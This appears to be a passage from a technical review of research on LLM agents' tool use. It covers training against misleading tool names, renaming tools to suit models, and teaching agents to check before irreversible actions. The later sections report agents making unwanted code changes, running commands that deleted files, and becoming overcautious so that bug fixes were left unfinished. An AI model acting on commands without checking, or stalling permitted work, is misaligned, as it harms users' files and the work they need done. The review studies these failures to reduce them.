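The team tested the method on the alteration it considered hardest at each of four levels. The first three rows of the table give the percentage change in accuracy relative to unaltered tools. In the adult-price trap, for example, the supervised agent's accuracy fell from 82.3% to 40.8%, a loss of 50.4%. The last row gives the percentage of impossible tasks that the agent declined. All figures are for agents after 800 training steps.

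| Test | Ordinary fine-tuning | All three alterations | Feedback only | Dead ends only | Wording only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar name, but description rules it out | −50.4 | −4.1 | −30.1 | −38.9 | −14.9 |
| Tool's response names a replacement | −45.3 | −5.3 | −3.2 | −36.5 | −34.2 |
| Tools depend on each other in reverse order | −28.0 | −9.8 | −27.0 | −31.7 | −10.6 |
| Fatal error with no alternative | 0.2 | 99.6 | 1.7 | 99.2 | 2.1 |

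All four results improved, though the agent still lost some accuracy on the first three tests. It did worst when the tools' order of dependence was reversed, losing nearly 10%. Each alteration helped mainly with the problem it resembled. For instance, practice with unexpected feedback barely helped with the reversed order or the dead ends.

The first row is the best evidence that training can weaken reliance on a misleading name. A loss of 4.1% implies an accuracy of about 79%, compared with 64.3% for the agent trained by reinforcement learning. Changing the wording alone removed most of the loss. This method closely resembles function masking, but it uses plausible new names instead of random ones and also varies the descriptions.

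More training did not bring the old problem back. The retrained agent's score in the trap went from 28.6% above the comparison score after 200 steps to 4.1% below it after 800, but probably mostly because the comparison score rose. That score seems to have risen from about 65% to 82% as the ordinary agent learned its tools. If so, the retrained agent's accuracy fell only from about 84% to 79%.

These results come from one 7-billion-parameter model and one set of map and price tools. The altered examples used the same tools as the tests, though Lv and colleagues generated the alterations without using the test changes. They don't report whether the method helps when a tool returns an empty result or when only a number in its description changes, so an agent that has learned to handle changed names could still misread a changed discount.

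### Learning from an agent that had tried the tools

*Lightweight Tool Probing* includes a training experiment with a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, as the teacher. The teacher attempted 400 tasks twice, once as usual and once with stored responses from its sandbox trials. The researchers kept the 127 tasks it solved both times. They then fine-tuned two copies of each of four smaller models, one on the ordinary transcripts and the other on the transcripts made with stored responses.

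Both copies trained only on tasks that the teacher had solved both ways, so neither had more or easier examples than the other. The table gives the percentage of 400 other tasks that each model solved without stored responses.

| Student model | Before training | Ordinary transcripts | Transcripts made with stored responses | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.50 | 22.75 | 30.00 | 7.25 |
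| Qwen3-8B | 15.25 | 34.00 | 42.00 | 8.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 28.75 | 48.50 | 52.75 | 4.25 |
| Qwen3-14B | 13.25 | 31.25 | 42.00 | 10.75 |

The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B on transcripts generated by the same teacher with two other methods. The resulting models solved 37% and 35% of the tasks, so the 42% in the table did not come simply from using a more elaborate method.

The students seem to have learned more from the teacher's actions than from the tool responses. Removing the stored responses from the training transcripts but keeping the teacher's actions changed accuracy by only 0.4 points on average across 24 comparisons. At test time, giving each trained student stored responses from its own trials lowered accuracy by 3 to 5 points for three of the four models and raised it by half a point for the fourth. The researchers suggest that the students had already absorbed much of the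 information, so the extra text distracted them. With this text added, Qwen3.5-9B kept rereading an empty file in a task it could complete without help.

The training and test tasks came from the same benchmark, and no tool changed between them, so the training probably gave the students better expectations about those tools rather than a habit of investigating tools. The experiment shows that evidence from trials can improve a model's prior expectations, which is useful when a company has stable tools and uses them often.

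### Giving new tools familiar names

A company can also keep the model unchanged and rename its tools to suit it. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* presents PA-Tool, a method from October 2025 for doing this. PA-Tool is meant for cases where a small model ignores the tools on its list and calls a plausible one that doesn't exist. It finds out what the model would have named the tool and uses that name.

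1. The model reads a tool's description and suggests a name for it 32 times, with some randomness.
2. The method counts how many of the other suggestions closely resemble each one. For suggestions $s_1, \ldots, s_N$, the score is

$$\phi(s_i) = \sum_{j \neq i} \mathbb{1}\left[d(s_i, s_j) \leq 0.2\,\ell_{\max}\right],$$

where $d$ is the number of single-character edits that turn one name into the other, and $\ell_{\max}$ is the length of the longest suggestion.

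3. The suggestion with the highest score becomes the tool's new name. The harness translates it back to the original when the model makes a call.

For example, the tool `Figlet` turns text into decorative lettering, and Llama 3.1 8B's preferred name for it was `ascii_converter`. If that 15-character name were the longest suggestion, names within three edits would count as similar, so `ascii_convert` would add to the score for `ascii_converter` but `text_to_ascii` would not.

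The method treats a dense cluster of similar suggestions as a sign that the model saw such names often in training. To test this, the researchers trained four models repeatedly on a set of tool definitions, and the models' suggestions became more tightly clustered.

#### How much renaming helped

The largest gain was 17 percentage points, with Llama 3.2 3B rising from 43.6% to 60.6% on a test of recognising when no suitable tool was available. On another benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B chose the right tool 68.6% of the time, up from 58.1%. Its calls to nonexistent tools fell by 80% on the tool-selection tests, and mix-ups between similar tools fell by 24%.

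Simpler methods sometimes did at least as well. On one test, Llama 3.2 3B scored 65.7% using the model's most frequent suggestion and 60.6% using PA-Tool. PA-Tool also slightly lowered one of Qwen2.5 3B's scores. The 80% reduction did not carry over to longer tasks. In simulated customer-service conversations, Llama 3.1 8B's naming errors fell from 115 to 98, about 15%, and the share of tasks it completed rose from 9.7% to 11.1%.

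Unlike fine-tuning, renaming can cover a new tool at once. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on one benchmark and tested it on another, it chose the right tool 61.0% of the time, and 59.1% with twice as much training data. Without fine-tuning, it chose the right tool 68.6% of the time when the researchers renamed the second benchmark's tools. Large models gain less from renaming on average because they make fewer naming errors, but GPT-4.1-mini improved by 12 points on tasks that needed several tools.

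Three people with software experience also compared the old and new names of 199 tools. They preferred the new name in just over half of their judgements and the old name in about a tenth.

#### Cursor's search and editing tools

Cursor applies the same principle in a commercial product. According to ZenML's *Optimizing Agent Harness for OpenAI Codex Models in Production* (2025), a summary of a Cursor post, OpenAI's Codex models had learned to search and edit files mainly through shell commands. Cursor wanted them to use its own tools, which are safer and work better in its interface, so it made the tools' names and definitions more like their shell equivalents. It modelled the name of its search tool on `rg`, the command for the search program ripgrep. Cursor made the change for every model it offers. The summary doesn't include a measurement of the effect.

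Cursor also changes how a tool works to suit the model. Heule and Katz explain in *Continually improving our agent harness* that OpenAI trains its models to edit files with patches, which list lines to add and remove, while Anthropic trains its models to replace one string with another. Both companies' models can use either format, but the unfamiliar one takes more reasoning and leads to more mistakes. Cursor therefore gives each model the format it was trained on. This is safer than changing only a tool's name, because the tool's behavior also matches the model's training.

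#### When a familiar name misleads

An agent that recognizes a tool's name, such as ripgrep, has expectations about what the tool is for, what arguments it takes, what form its output takes and what an empty result means. If the tool matches those expectations, the agent can use it correctly on the first call.

Suppose instead that a company names its search tool `rg`, after ripgrep, but the tool stops after 50 matches without reporting that there are more. Ripgrep has no such limit by default. An agent renaming a function might change the 50 uses it finds and miss the rest, which would break the program. If the tool were named `search_first_50`, the agent would have a reason to search again. The accounts of Cursor's tool don't suggest that it has such a limit.

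PA-Tool has a related weakness because it bases names on descriptions and leaves the descriptions unchanged. If a description omits something important, the name may omit it too. The company's `stash` command has the description "Stash a file for the team", so a model might suggest `stash_file` or `share_file`. An agent couldn't tell from either name that the command deletes the local copy. The PA-Tool benchmarks measure whether a model chooses and uses the expected tools, not whether it overlooks an undocumented side effect.

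A familiar name can also become misleading later, if the tool changes and the harness keeps the name. This is the same trap that Lv and colleagues built with the adult-price tool. A company that renames its tools should therefore generate a new name whenever a tool's behaviour changes. It could reserve familiar names for tools that closely match the originals, and use a name like `upload_then_delete_local` for a tool with a dangerous difference.

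### Training an agent to check first

Training has made models better at reading descriptions, but there is no comparable evidence that it can teach them to habitually check before they act. No published work from 2026 appears to have trained an agent to investigate before an irreversible action and measured both the damage avoided and the needless checks added.

Agents could benefit from a habit of reading definitions before they act. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found that coding agents tend to act before reading the files their task depends on, and that tests of the finished work often miss the resulting misbehaviour.

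#### Why ordinary rewards may not teach checking

Reinforcement learning usually rewards an agent for completing the task. Suppose an agent earns 1 point per completed task, and its deletion tool removes something extra in 5% of training tasks. A check always reveals the problem in time but subtracts 0.05 points. If extra deletions don't affect the reward, an agent that never checks averages 1 point and one that always checks averages 0.95, so training favours skipping the check. If each extra deletion subtracts 10 points, the averages are 0.5 and 0.95, and training favours checking. These figures are invented, but they show that the reward has to penalise the damage, and that some of the training tools have to cause it.

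An agent may not learn to look for information even when that information would help. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (2026) reports that rewards rose during training while agents gathered no more information than before. The researchers attribute this to agents making poor use of what they learn, so a good question earns little extra reward and training doesn't reinforce asking it. When the researchers applied a better method of updating beliefs to the answers to the same questions, informative questions were much more closely linked to reward.

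*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) finds that multi-turn reinforcement learning helps agents most after errors and late in long tasks, and doesn't consistently improve individual actions. An agent that recovers well from mistakes is still dangerous if it makes one that is hard to undo, such as deleting a database.

#### The nearest training results

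The closest evidence on needless checking comes from medicine. *Reinforcement Learning In Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning* (2026) trained agents to request patient information before recommending treatment. Training rewarded requests for information relevant to the decision and penalised redundant ones. On 142 test cases, one training method reduced requests by 4.65 per case, while another increased them by 2.22. The two methods raised the score for information gathering by 0.63 and 0.83 points respectively on a five-point scale.

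A reward can make an agent's questions more useful, and whether the agent asks more or fewer depends on the training method. But requesting a patient's records is a normal part of treatment planning, whereas an agent that checks a familiar-looking deletion command has to doubt something that seems obvious. The study also did not measure harm.

*Toolcompass* (2026) found that ordinary reinforcement learning led a model to group tools by application rather than by function, which makes it harder to apply experience from one application to another. Its training method aims to make agents more selective, so that they try unfamiliar tools that plausibly do the right job. This could reduce wasted calls, but it wouldn't make trying a tool like `stash` any safer.

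#### Instructions and enforced checks

For now, developers mostly add the habit from outside the model. The prompt in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) tells the agent to investigate unfamiliar files before deleting or overwriting them. Instructions like this can help, but they can also make an agent too cautious. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026), Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues gave agents 200 reports of bugs that were already fixed. The agents made unwanted changes in 35% to 65% of cases. Telling them to reproduce the bug first reduced these changes, but they then tended to leave partly fixed bugs unfinished.

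*Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) proposes a more deliberate check, in which the agent works out what it would observe if its planned action were wrong, then looks for those signs before acting, using only actions that change nothing. The researchers suggest that agents already have much of the ability to correct themselves and need a procedure that brings it out. If so, training could aim to make the procedure automatic.

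A harness can also require an agent to check before it acts. The one in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) blocks the agent from overwriting a file it hasn't read in the current session. This works regardless of what the model has learned, but reading a file doesn't show the agent what an unfamiliar command will do to that file.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) tested that harder case with 11 tasks in which a routine command had hidden destructive effects. No agent reliably prevented the damage on an ordinary file system. The researchers then used YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes for review before making them permanent. In one task, Claude ran a formatting command, saw that it had deleted two documentation files, and undid the changes. It read the script and recognised it as destructive only after undoing them. In another, an agent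 saw that two settings files had changed and accepted the changes as expected fixes, though the user could still reject them.
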